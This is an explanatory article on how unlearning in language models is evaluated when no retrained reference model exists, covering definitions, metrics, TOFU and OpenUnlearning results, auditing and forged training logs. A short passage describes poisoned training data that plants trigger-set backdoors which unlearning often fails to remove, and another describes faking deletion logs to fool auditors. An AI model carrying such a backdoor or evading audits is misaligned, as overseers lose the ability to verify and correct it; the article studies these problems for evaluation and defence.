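# Evaluating unlearning in language models without a retrained reference model

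## What the retrained model is for and why it is usually missing

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data, or of chosen knowledge, from a model after training. Much of the current work concerns large language models. The textbook way to check whether unlearning has worked is to compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without the chosen data. For large models, this retrained model rarely exists, so researchers rely on benchmark scores, comparisons with other models, statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data, and attempts to extract or revive what the method was meant to remove. Each substitute relies on an assumption about how the retrained model would have behaved.

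### Models, data and methods

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over all other tokens. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 give 0.36. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that the tokens that come next in the training text get higher probabilities. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities.

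Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses web-scale text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a company's support records. Developers often fine-tune an openly available pretrained model on their own data. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, expect most deletion requests to concern this private fine-tuning data.

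Neither stage stores a fact in one identifiable place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast a model with a database, where an administrator can find and delete a row. Nobody can cleanly locate a single training example in a model's parameters. People want data or knowledge removed from models for several reasons. The first is privacy, because Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers commonly read it as covering trained models, though Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still debated. The second is copyright, and The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The third is safety, since a model may have absorbed knowledge useful for building weapons or breaking into computers.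 Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, groups the first two motives as "access revocation" and the third, along with the repair of biased or outdated content, as model correction. He thinks correction can tolerate weaker guarantees because no law entitles a particular person to it.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a pretrained model on 4,000 customer records, and one customer asks the company to delete the 40 that belong to them. The following terms describe the models and datasets involved.

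| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | The training data whose effect should go | The customer's 40 records |
| Retain set | The rest of the training data, whose effect should stay | The other 3,960 records |
| Original model | The model trained on everything, just before unlearning | The model after fine-tuning on all 4,000 |
| Unlearned model | What an unlearning method produces from the original model | The company's repaired model |
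| Retrained model | A model trained from scratch on the retain set only | The pretrained model, fine-tuned afresh on the 3,960 |
| Earlier checkpoint | A version saved before training on the forget set | The pretrained model before any fine-tuning |
| Stand-in reference | Any model, dataset or number that takes the retrained model's place | The earlier checkpoint's score on a test |
| Floor | The score of a model that never saw the forget set | Whatever such a model would get by guessing or from other sources |

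Names vary between papers. For example, Miao and colleagues use "original" only for the pretrained model before fine-tuning, which is an earlier checkpoint in the table's terms.

Four methods of producing the unlearned model are common in the literature. Gradient ascent changes the parameters to increase the loss on the forget set, which makes those texts less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of each text, but its updates shrink as that probability drops below the level the original model gave it. This slows the general breakdown that gradient ascent tends to cause. Representation misdirection (RMU) steers the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, towards a random vector whenever the input concerns the unwanted subject. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer questions about the forget set with "I don't know"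 or something similar. Developers often add a second term to the loss, computed on the retain set, to preserve the model's other abilities.

In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and refusal training as attempts at suppression. Under suppression, the model may still encode the information but should behave as if it did not. They add that several recent findings suggest the removal methods may also work mostly by suppression. None of the four methods has a proof that the resulting model matches one that never saw the data, so their success has to be tested.

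### Why a retrained model would settle the question

The customer's 40 records cannot have shaped the retrained model's parameters, because they were never in its training data. Anything the model can still produce about that customer comes from other data or from guesswork. The retrained model therefore defines the correct result for every test, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose the original model correctly answers 90 of 100 questions about the forget set, and the unlearned model correctly answers 5. If the retrained model would also get about 5, the unlearning has succeeded. But if the retrained model would get 20, because some answers are guessable and others follow from the retained records, then the unlearned model is avoiding answers that a model never trained on the forget set would have given. That is a sign of over-unlearning, and a careful observer could use the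 gap to work out what the company tried to hide. An evaluator who sees a score of 5 needs the retrained model to tell these two cases apart. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) similarly notes that a model that declines every question can score close to zero while behaving quite unlike a retrained one.

Training involves chance, for example in the starting parameters and the order of the data, so two retrained models will differ somewhat. A strict comparison therefore needs many unlearned models and many retrained ones. Liu describes a 2023 machine-unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which entrants had to produce 512 unlearned models, which the organisers compared with 512 retrained models they had kept secret. On the competition's measure of closeness, the retrained models scored about 0.19, the winning entry about 0.12 and plain gradient ascent about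 0.06, so the organisers could tell how far the best method fell short. However, the models were small image classifiers trained on faces, and a comparable test would be too expensive for a large language model.

Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained model shows whether the forget set still has influence, but it does not guarantee that certain outputs will never appear. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a given phone number could still generate that number, because it has learned the format from other phone numbers.

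### Why it is missing

Papers most often give cost as the reason for not retraining. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts a single training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, cost $490 million and took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Retraining a model would cost less than developing it did, because most of the experiments could be skipped. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. Even so, a company is unlikely to repeat a run of that size to check whether one person's records have been unlearned. Better chips are unlikely to solve the problem, because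 the computing power used to train frontier language models is rising about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026).

Liu suggests that a provider could spread the cost of retraining by collecting deletion requests and satisfying them together at its next scheduled retraining. This might serve the people who asked, after a delay, but it would not give evaluators a clean reference. The new model will probably also differ in its data, design and training recipe, and any of these could cause a difference in behaviour. With SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the developer splits the training data into N parts from the start, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. A deletion request then means retraining only one part, at roughly 1/N of the full cost. But Lizzo and Heck (2026) observe in *Unlearning in LLMs* that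 sharding is impractical once a model has been fully trained and deployed.

Even a developer that can afford retraining may be unable to do it, because it also requires the original data, the code and settings that processed it, and a record of which documents came from where. Yoon and colleagues note that the training pipeline and detailed provenance may no longer be available. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that external auditors cannot access proprietary training data. People outside the company, who have the strongest reason to distrust a claim of deletion, are therefore least able to train the model that would test it.

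The hardest requests name a piece of knowledge instead of a set of documents. Liu gives the example of finding every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens of text. A fact such as who holds the US presidency appears in news articles, books, private messages and blog posts. Similarly, a newspaper that wants its articles removed cannot list every quotation and paraphrase of them. Bogen and colleagues ask where to stop. Someone removing Spiderman from an image model's training data could delete all the copyrighted pictures they can find, but would still have to decide whether to delete photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween.

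Each way of drawing the boundary defines a different retain set, and so a different retrained model with a different floor. In the customer's case, the right reference is well defined but takes a lot of computing power to train. For "knowledge of how to make a toxin", there is no single right reference, even with unlimited computing power, until someone decides which chemistry texts count. This ambiguity seems a more serious objection to treating the retrained model as a universal standard than the computing power needed to train it.

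Training the reference model is practical mainly when the forget set is part of a small fine-tuning dataset, as in the table's example. The researcher can then go back to the pretrained model and fine-tune it on the retain set alone, which takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Benchmarks built on invented people use this approach.

Miao and colleagues also note the paradox that, outside such experiments, anyone who has the retrained model can simply deploy it and doesn't need unlearning. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) likewise describes the retrained model as what approximate methods try to avoid producing. Researchers therefore have the reference when they train both models to study a method, but it is missing in deployment, where someone wants to know whether a particular model has forgotten a particular thing. Applying a laboratory result to a deployed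 model assumes that the method works equally well on a different model with different data.

Researchers disagree about how to respond. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models, and they restate the goal as a model that no longer memorises the forget set and preserves everything else. Yoon and colleagues object to this kind of restatement, arguing that the difficulty of reaching a target does not change what the target is. They say authors without a retrained model should name the proxy they use and justify it. For evaluation, the second position looks stronger, because testing whether a model no longer memorises the forget set still requires a number at which memorising stops. That number is the floor, and it can come only from a reference or an assumption.

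### Four statistical tools

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. ROUGE-L, the version most common in unlearning work, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Its recall form divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reference. In an example from Miao and colleagues, the reference is "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling", which is ten words if "J.K." counts as one. The wrong answer "The author of the Harry Potter series is Jhon" shares eight words in order and scores 0.8. The correct answer "J.K. Rowling is their author" shares only two in order and scores 0.2. If low overlap counts as forgetting, the model that knows the answer appears to have forgotten more. *ReLearn* (2025) attributes this weakness to ROUGE-L treating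 all tokens equally, so that filler words count as much as the name.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well a score separates two groups. For each possible threshold, the curve plots the share of one group that scores above it against the share of the other group that does. The area under the curve equals the chance that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, with ties counting half. Suppose three texts from the training data score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unseen texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The training text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score ranks the groups no better than chance. If the AUC is well below 0.5, the score still separates the groups, but in reverse. Membership inference applies AUC to texts, as in the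 example above. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) applies it to whole models, to test whether a metric gives higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that lack it.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance compares two sets of scores. If F(x) is the share of a model's scores at or below x, the KS distance is the largest gap between the two models' shares at any x, max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|. Suppose an unlearned model gives the correct answers to four questions probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the retrained model gives them 0.35, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. At x = 0.3, three quarters of the unlearned model's scores are at or below x and none of the retrained model's are. No gap is larger, so the distance is 0.75. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 when every score in one set is below every score in the other.

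The p-value for such a distance is the probability of one at least as large if both sets of scores came from the same distribution. There are 70 ways to divide eight ranked scores into two groups of four, and 16 of them produce a distance of 0.75 or more, so the p-value here is 16/70, or about 0.23. With 40 questions per model, the same distance would have a p-value below one in a billion.

A researcher testing a drug hopes for a small p-value as evidence of a difference, but evaluators comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one often hope for a large p-value, which they take as a sign that the two behave alike. In the four-question example, the p-value is well above the conventional threshold of 0.05 despite a distance of 0.75, because four questions are too few to detect almost any difference. A high p-value is weak evidence of forgetting unless the test had enough questions to detect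 a difference that mattered.

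## What counts as forgetting

A developer that says its model has forgotten something may be making any of three claims. The first is that the model now matches one that never saw the data. The second, non-disclosure, is that the model does not give out the information when asked, even if its parameters still hold it. The third is that the model has lost a capability, such as explaining how to culture a dangerous virus.

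A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A filter that blocks every answer containing a customer's name achieves non-disclosure but leaves the parameters unchanged. A retrained model satisfies the first claim by definition but may still fail at non-disclosure. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. If a user types in the person's address and demographic details, the model may combine them with what it learned about the others and reveal the person's health status.

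Which claim matters depends on why someone asked for deletion. Bogen and colleagues note that hiding the outputs might not be a relevant remedy if a company used personal data without consent. Non-disclosure was enough in a 2019 case, in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of searches in the relevant countries but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. When the knowledge is hazardous, the developer wants to remove the capability because of what a user could do with the model's help.

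### The formal definitions

Only the first claim has a standard mathematical definition. Let D be the full training set, F the forget set and R the retain set. Since chance makes retrained models differ, write Θ_R for the random model that training on R produces, Θ′ for the random model that comes out of unlearning, and L(Θ) for the probability distribution of a random model Θ. Yoon and colleagues define exact unlearning as

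L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R) for every D and every F within it.

In words, every possible model must be as likely to come out of unlearning as out of retraining. Approximate unlearning relaxes this to

Dist(L(Θ′), L(Θ_R)) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of the distance between two distributions and τ is the largest distance allowed. Dist may compare the models' parameters or their behaviour, for example their answers to a fixed set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues accept many choices of Dist, as long as the comparison is always with retraining on R.

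A widely used version comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a computation can reveal about the data behind it. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ, and
Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ.

S can stand for any property a tester might check, such as "completes the customer's phone number correctly". ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. Suppose 2% of retrained models would complete the number by luck. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most 2.3% of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 5, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules out nothing. The second inequality limits over-unlearning. If 20% of retrained models would guess some other fact correctly, then at ε = 0.1 at least 18% of unlearned models must guess it.

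Unlearning methods are called certified if they come with a proof that they meet an (ε, δ) bound. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, note that most such proofs require a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and only a handful of recent proofs don't require convexity.

All three definitions describe how a procedure behaves over many possible runs. A deployed model comes from one run, so even a perfect examination of it could not establish that the procedure meets any of the definitions.

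### Whether only the first claim deserves the name

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers should reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the first claim. Their argument has five premises:

1. A deletion request under a privacy law or a licence concerns particular data. The forget set is therefore definite, and retraining without it fixes the correct result.
2. Many tasks that papers call unlearning start from a policy about what the model should output. This brings in the boundary problem described earlier: "Forget Stephen King" may or may not cover discussion of the film adaptations.
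3. The usual methods for such tasks include refusal training, scrambling internal activations and overwriting one fact with another. They change what the model outputs, with no guarantee that it matches a retrained model.
4. Benchmarks commonly count a failure to produce the reference answer as forgetting. This favours whichever method blocks answers most reliably.
5. Training data can leave behind a derived capability, which is a skill or habit that extends beyond the examples that taught it. Questions taken from the forget set do not detect it.

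They conclude that the other aims are legitimate but need other names, such as suppression, editing or alignment, and other baselines.

Yoon and colleagues also record several opposing views. One is that users mostly need non-disclosure, because the harm comes from exposure. They agree that this is often a sufficient aim, but reply that a test covers only the prompts somebody tried, and that paraphrases, other languages or a little further training often bring the content back. However, a model that reveals the information when a prompt is paraphrased has also failed at non-disclosure, so this example seems to show that non-disclosure is hard to verify, not that it is the wrong goal.

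Yoon and colleagues respond to the objection that retraining is infeasible by saying that authors should name and justify a proxy, as described earlier. A third objection is that the retrained model may be the wrong target. It may invent plausible but false answers because it lacks the deleted facts, and it may still answer correctly if the same information appears elsewhere in its training data. Yoon and colleagues accept both points. They say that a deletion claim doesn't guarantee that the model will answer accurately or decline to answer, and that anyone who wants it to abstain is asking for something other than deletion.

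The mildest proposal is to keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". This has been called a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and baseline. It concedes most of the dispute over the word, but the distinction still matters for evaluation. A low score on forget-set questions is evidence that the model doesn't disclose the information, but it is evidence that the data's influence has been removed only when compared with what a retrained model would score.

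### Three hard cases

Suppose a customer's address is in the forget set and also in another customer's delivery record, which the company keeps. The retrained model could learn the address from that record, so under the first claim the unlearned model should be able to give it too, whereas under non-disclosure giving it is a failure. An evaluator who counts every correct answer as a leak will therefore mark down a model that satisfies the first claim.

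The second case, from Yoon and colleagues, concerns reasoning skill. A developer trains a model on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, without permission, and later has to unlearn them. Refusing to answer those problems would leave the skill intact, so the test uses new problems of a different kind. If the original model solves 70% of these and the retrained model would solve 55%, the right score after unlearning is 55%. Under the first claim, this fall is the intended result, but a developer following the common practice of checking that general abilities survive unlearning would normally read it as damage.

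Poisoned data is the third case. An attacker plants training examples that teach the model an unwanted behaviour, often one set off by a particular trigger. Because the attacker is trying to instil a behaviour rather than a memorised text, an evaluator can measure directly whether the behaviour persists. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025), whose work Yoon and colleagues summarise, used forget sets containing only poisoned samples and found that existing methods often failed to remove the behaviour, across several types of attack and model.

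Retraining can fail here as well, because the owner may find only some of the poisoned examples. As Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain in *Potion*, a model retrained without the identified examples will learn the trigger again from the rest. The retrained model then fully satisfies the first claim for the examples the owner identified, but still has the capability the owner wanted to remove.

### The floor

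In each of these cases, judging the first claim requires knowing the floor, which is the score of a model that never saw the forget set. An evaluator without a retrained model has to assume a value for the floor, sometimes without noticing. Three assumptions are especially common.

Evaluators often take 25% as the floor on four-option multiple-choice questions, because random guessing gives that score. But a model with general knowledge of biology may be able to reject some wrong options in a question about a specific virus. Its expected score is 33% if it can rule out one wrong option per question, and 50% if it can rule out two.

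Membership inference evaluations usually assume that a model that has forgotten the forget set will score an AUC of 0.5. This holds if the forget set and the unseen comparison texts differ only in that the original model trained on the forget set. If one group is more recent or simpler in style, a model that saw neither may still score them differently. *OpenUnlearning* notes that perfectly matched comparison texts are hard to construct, so benchmarks often calibrate against a retrained model's AUC.

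A model that was never fine-tuned on a text can still generate output that overlaps with it, so forgetting does not require zero overlap. Many papers imply that it does by treating lower overlap with the reference answer as better. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two openly available models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B, on three benchmark datasets: MUSE (news and books), TOFU (invented authors) and WMDP (hazardous knowledge). Each pretrained model was fine-tuned once on all the data and once, starting afresh, with a tenth of the data removed. When prompted with the first half of each removed text, the retrained models wrote continuations with a ROUGE-L recall of 0.21 to 0.44 against the real second half. The scores were closest for Llama2-7B on WMDP, where the model fine-tuned on all the data scored 0.31 and the retrained model scored 0.22, about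 70% as much, without having been fine-tuned on those texts.

An evaluator can misjudge unlearning by setting the floor, the score expected of a model that never learned the material, too low or too high. If the true floor on a multiple-choice test is 33% and the evaluator assumes 25%, a correctly unlearned model will seem to retain some knowledge, while an over-unlearned model that scores 25% will seem correctly unlearned. If the evaluator sets the floor too high, a model that still has some of the knowledge will pass.

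### Why a lower score can be worse

The ranking of methods in *OpenUnlearning* shows how much the floor can matter. *OpenUnlearning* applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned on TOFU, to remove a tenth of the invented authors. The forgetting score in the table combines four measures of how well a model can still produce or recognise the answers, and a higher score means less remaining knowledge. The privacy score comes from four membership inference attacks, and the utility score from measures of general ability and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score pulls it down sharply.

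| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
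| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not use the original model's probabilities as a reference. UNDIAL lowers the model's confidence in the unwanted tokens. AltPO trains the model towards plausible alternative answers, and the two methods whose names begin with "Idk" train it to refuse.

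The retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, although it never saw the removed authors. Ranking the eight methods by distance from 0.31 puts SimNPO first and GradDiff last. Ranking by highest score would instead put GradDiff first, with 0.97, and the retrained model seventh out of nine. The privacy scores support the ranking by distance at both ends. GradDiff makes the true answers far less probable than a model that had never seen the texts would, and its privacy score is close to zero.

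The overall score only partly corrects for this, because forgetting beyond the floor still raises it. RMU scores 0.47 on forgetting, and its overall score is almost the same as SimNPO's. If its forgetting score were 0.31 and the other two scores stayed the same, its overall score would fall from 0.52 to about 0.44. The way the researchers chose settings may also have encouraged over-unlearning. They tried 27 settings per method and chose among them using only the forgetting and utility scores, since the privacy score needs a retrained model that a real developer would not have. They warn that other ranking schemes produce very different orders.

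### What a leak shows, and what its absence shows

The (ε, δ) definition covers every testable property S, so one property on which the unlearned and retrained models clearly differ is enough to refute a claim that they closely match. Agreement on any number of properties doesn't prove the claim, because others remain untested. A leak rate reliably above the floor shows that the forget set still has influence, but failing to find a leak doesn't rule that influence out.

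Testing for non-disclosure, by contrast, requires no baseline. If the developer promised that the model would never give out a phone number, one disclosure breaks the promise, wherever the model got the number.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues turned this asymmetry into a formal audit. They divide the candidate data into batches. In each run they train a model on the retain set and a random half of the batches, apply the unlearning method to that half, and then try to identify from the unlearned model which batches were in its original training data. Random guessing would be right half the time. A success rate reliably above that gives a lower bound on ε at a chosen confidence level. On image data and Shakespeare's text, methods without proofs, including gradient ascent variants and further training on the retain set, often had lower bounds above 50 to 60. An ε of 50 allows a probability to grow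 by a factor of more than 10²¹, so it gives no useful guarantee. The certified methods had very small lower bounds, consistent with their proofs. But a small lower bound does not establish that ε is small, because a better attack might raise the bound. The audit also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, which makes it infeasible for large language models.

A model that passed earlier unlearning tests can fail a new kind of test. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that testers can still distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones by slightly altering the inputs, even when none of the training data was poisoned. A negative result is also weak evidence of forgetting unless the same test succeeds on the original model. For example, if an attack cannot extract a phone number even before unlearning, its failure afterwards does not show that the model forgot the number.

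### Why the weights alone cannot prove deletion

The retrained model can itself be challenged as a standard. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that training with or without a given example can produce the same weights, so nobody can prove deletion by examining the weights. Training usually proceeds in small steps, each using the average update from a batch of examples. Two different batches can have almost the same average, especially if they are large.

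This gives a dishonest developer a way to fake a deletion, which Thudi and colleagues call forging. Suppose an auditor asks for the training log, which records the weights after each step and the batch that led to the next one. The auditor recomputes each step and accepts it if the result is close enough to the recorded weights. For every step whose batch included the customer's record, the developer draws many random batches without it and logs the one that gives the closest update. The log then describes training without the record, but the model has not changed. In experiments on a small classifier of handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches that reproduced single steps with an error of around one in a million.

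They conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm a developer runs, and that proving it requires outsiders to examine that process. They say this invalidates approximate methods that are justified by the weights they produce.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) questioned how practical forging is by comparing forging errors with the small numerical differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a computation on other hardware. When the forger replaced whole batches, the errors were several orders of magnitude larger than this noise, so an auditor could spot them. When the forger replaced one example within a batch, the error varied and was sometimes close to the noise. This second case is more worrying because a deletion request may concern a single record.

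Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable substitutes are rare. Under mild conditions, the volume of data points that imitate a given update to within an error ε (not the privacy parameter above) shrinks in proportion to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is the number of directions in which changing the data barely affects the update. If d − r is 100 and ε is 0.01, the factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A forger would therefore have to use highly unusual data, which Dixit, Hui and Saab argue an auditor could detect with statistical tests.

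Both replies make faked logs less of a threat, but they work only if the auditor can see the training log. The conclusion of Thudi and colleagues still holds for a customer or regulator who has only the finished model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also says that definitions based on retraining are generally not auditable. It proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed, which needs no retrained model.

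The order in which a model saw its training data also affects whether an unlearning method can reach the target. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of several language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to one of the datasets. With gradient ascent on a Llama model of about eight billion parameters, the average log-probability of the unwanted responses fell by 14.9 when that dataset had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when it had come last. They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that gradient ascent drives two copies trained in different orders further and further apart, so they cannot both stay close to a single retrained model. Even if each order has its own retrained model, a method that uses only the forget set cannot adjust for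 the order the developer followed. The result does not cover methods that also train on the retain set.

### What unlearning can deliver for policy

Bogen and colleagues (usually cited as Cooper et al., 2025) question whether matching a retrained model would achieve what lawmakers want. Their evidence includes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images, which makes it in effect a model retrained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data includes people's own photographs, some perhaps taken at Disney World.

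They also consider a copyright defendant who retrains a model without the plaintiff's work, gets similar output and argues that the work was not the cause. They reject this argument because copies and derivative works may remain in the training data. They also find the reverse argument flawed, that different output shows the work was the cause, because two models trained on identical data can produce different outputs.

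On safety, they point out that a model can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, and that a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge do not cover either possibility.

They recommend that researchers test a specific method against a specific legal requirement, and that policymakers treat unlearning as one tool among several and decide what counts as a reasonable best effort. They expect regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps to remove the data and suppress related outputs, without demanding perfect results. This lowers the standard of proof, but someone still has to show by measurement that the steps had an effect.

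### When the original model is still available

Wu and colleagues show that even exact retraining may fail to protect the deleted data. They consider an attacker who has both the original and the retrained model, which can happen when a developer publishes a model's weights and people keep the old version. The attacker also knows the first half of each deleted text and uses differences between the two models' predictions to help reconstruct the second half.

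On MUSE, the retrained version of Phi-1.5 exactly reproduced the second half of 0.4% of the deleted texts, and the original model did so for 10.1%. Using both models together raised this to 22.4%. The gain was smaller for Llama2-7B, from 38.4% with the original alone to 43.8% with both. Still, using both models extracted more text than using the original alone on all three datasets.

The information comes from the original model, and comparing it with the retrained model makes that information easier to find. The retrained model was not fine-tuned on the texts, and the result does not show that it remembers them. The result refutes the inference that data is private once a model matches one that never saw it. Releasing the retrained model can leave the person who asked for deletion worse off, because an attacker can compare it with the original to see where they differ.

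## Benchmarks built on fictional people and inserted texts

Retraining takes little compute when the model was trained on the forget set only during a short fine-tuning stage, because a researcher has to repeat only that stage. Several benchmarks create this situation on purpose. Their designers fine-tune a pretrained model on new material and designate part of that material as the forget set.

The pretrained model must not already know the new material, so designers either invent it, as in TOFU (2024), or choose real texts that are not in the pretraining data, as in MUSE (2024). Both benchmarks remain in use. *PreUnlearn* (2026) divides current work into "fine-tuning-then-unlearning", which includes TOFU and MUSE, and direct unlearning of knowledge that the model acquired in pretraining.

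### TOFU

*TOFU*, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers for each. The researchers fixed details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance. In an early trial without this step, most of the authors GPT-4 invented were born in the 1970s, and their book titles often contained "echoes" and "whispers".

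The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. The smallest forget set is 40 items out of 4,000, the same proportions as in the customer example. Fine-tuning on all 200 authors raised the ROUGE score of Llama-2-7B's answers from 0.36 to 0.98. Before fine-tuning, the model had not been trained on any data about the authors, so the 0.36 presumably reflects words that an answer shares with its question, such as the author's name.

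TOFU's main test of forgetting starts from the truth ratio, which compares how probable a model finds wrong answers and a right one:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer)^(1/length)

Length is the number of tokens. Taking the root keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because their probability is a product of more terms. The right answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. GPT-4 generated the paraphrase and five wrong answers in the same form.

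Suppose the question is what the father of Ilse Varga, an invented novelist, does for a living, and the paraphrased answer is "He keeps bees". The original model gives the answer's three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the cube root of their product, 0.216, is 0.6. The same calculation for five wrong answers, such as "He drives trams", gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, an average of 0.12. The truth ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.6 = 0.2, so the model clearly favours the right answer. A retrained model might give 0.3 to the right answer and an average of 0.3 to the wrong ones, for a ratio of 1, which indicates no preference.

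The evaluator calculates this ratio for every question in the forget set, with both the unlearned model and the retrained model. Forget quality is the p-value of the KS distance D between the two sets of ratios. With n questions per model, it is approximately 2 × e^(−nD²). Suppose the forget set has two authors, and 22 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios are at or below 0.6, compared with 12 of the retrained model's. If no other point shows a larger gap, D is 10/40 = 0.25 and forget quality is 2 × e^(−2.5), or about 0.16, which is above the 0.05 threshold, so the model passes.

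The same distance would fail badly on a larger forget set:

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality if D = 0.25 | Largest D that passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.000007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.00000000003 | 0.10 |

Forget quality depends on both the number of questions and how close the models are, so scores from forget sets of different sizes are not comparable.

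Maini and colleagues checked that the measure gives sensible results at the extremes. They fine-tuned models on 90%, 95% and 99% of the fictional authors, and none of these models was trained on the questions used for the comparison. Comparing them with one another gave p-values of 0.77 to 0.99. Comparing a model trained on all the fictional authors with a retrained one gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹.

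However, a broken model can also score well. One that produces random words gives right and wrong answers similarly tiny probabilities, so its truth ratios can resemble the retrained model's. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and pair forget quality with a second score, model utility. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: probability, ROUGE and truth ratio, each measured on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. None of their four baseline methods reached a forget quality of 0.05 with two authors to forget. With more authors, some did, but those models had become unusable; one unlearned model answered a question about an author's career with "running running running".

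Scores on TOFU improved quickly. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported that ULD, a method that adjusts the original model's predictions using those of a second model, reached a forget quality of 0.99 on the two-author set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

Later gains can look larger than they are. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) reports raising one method's forget quality from 0.0878 to 0.7934 with ten authors to forget. Under the formula, these scores correspond to a drop in D from about 0.125 to about 0.07. This is a real improvement, but both scores pass the usual threshold.

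### MUSE

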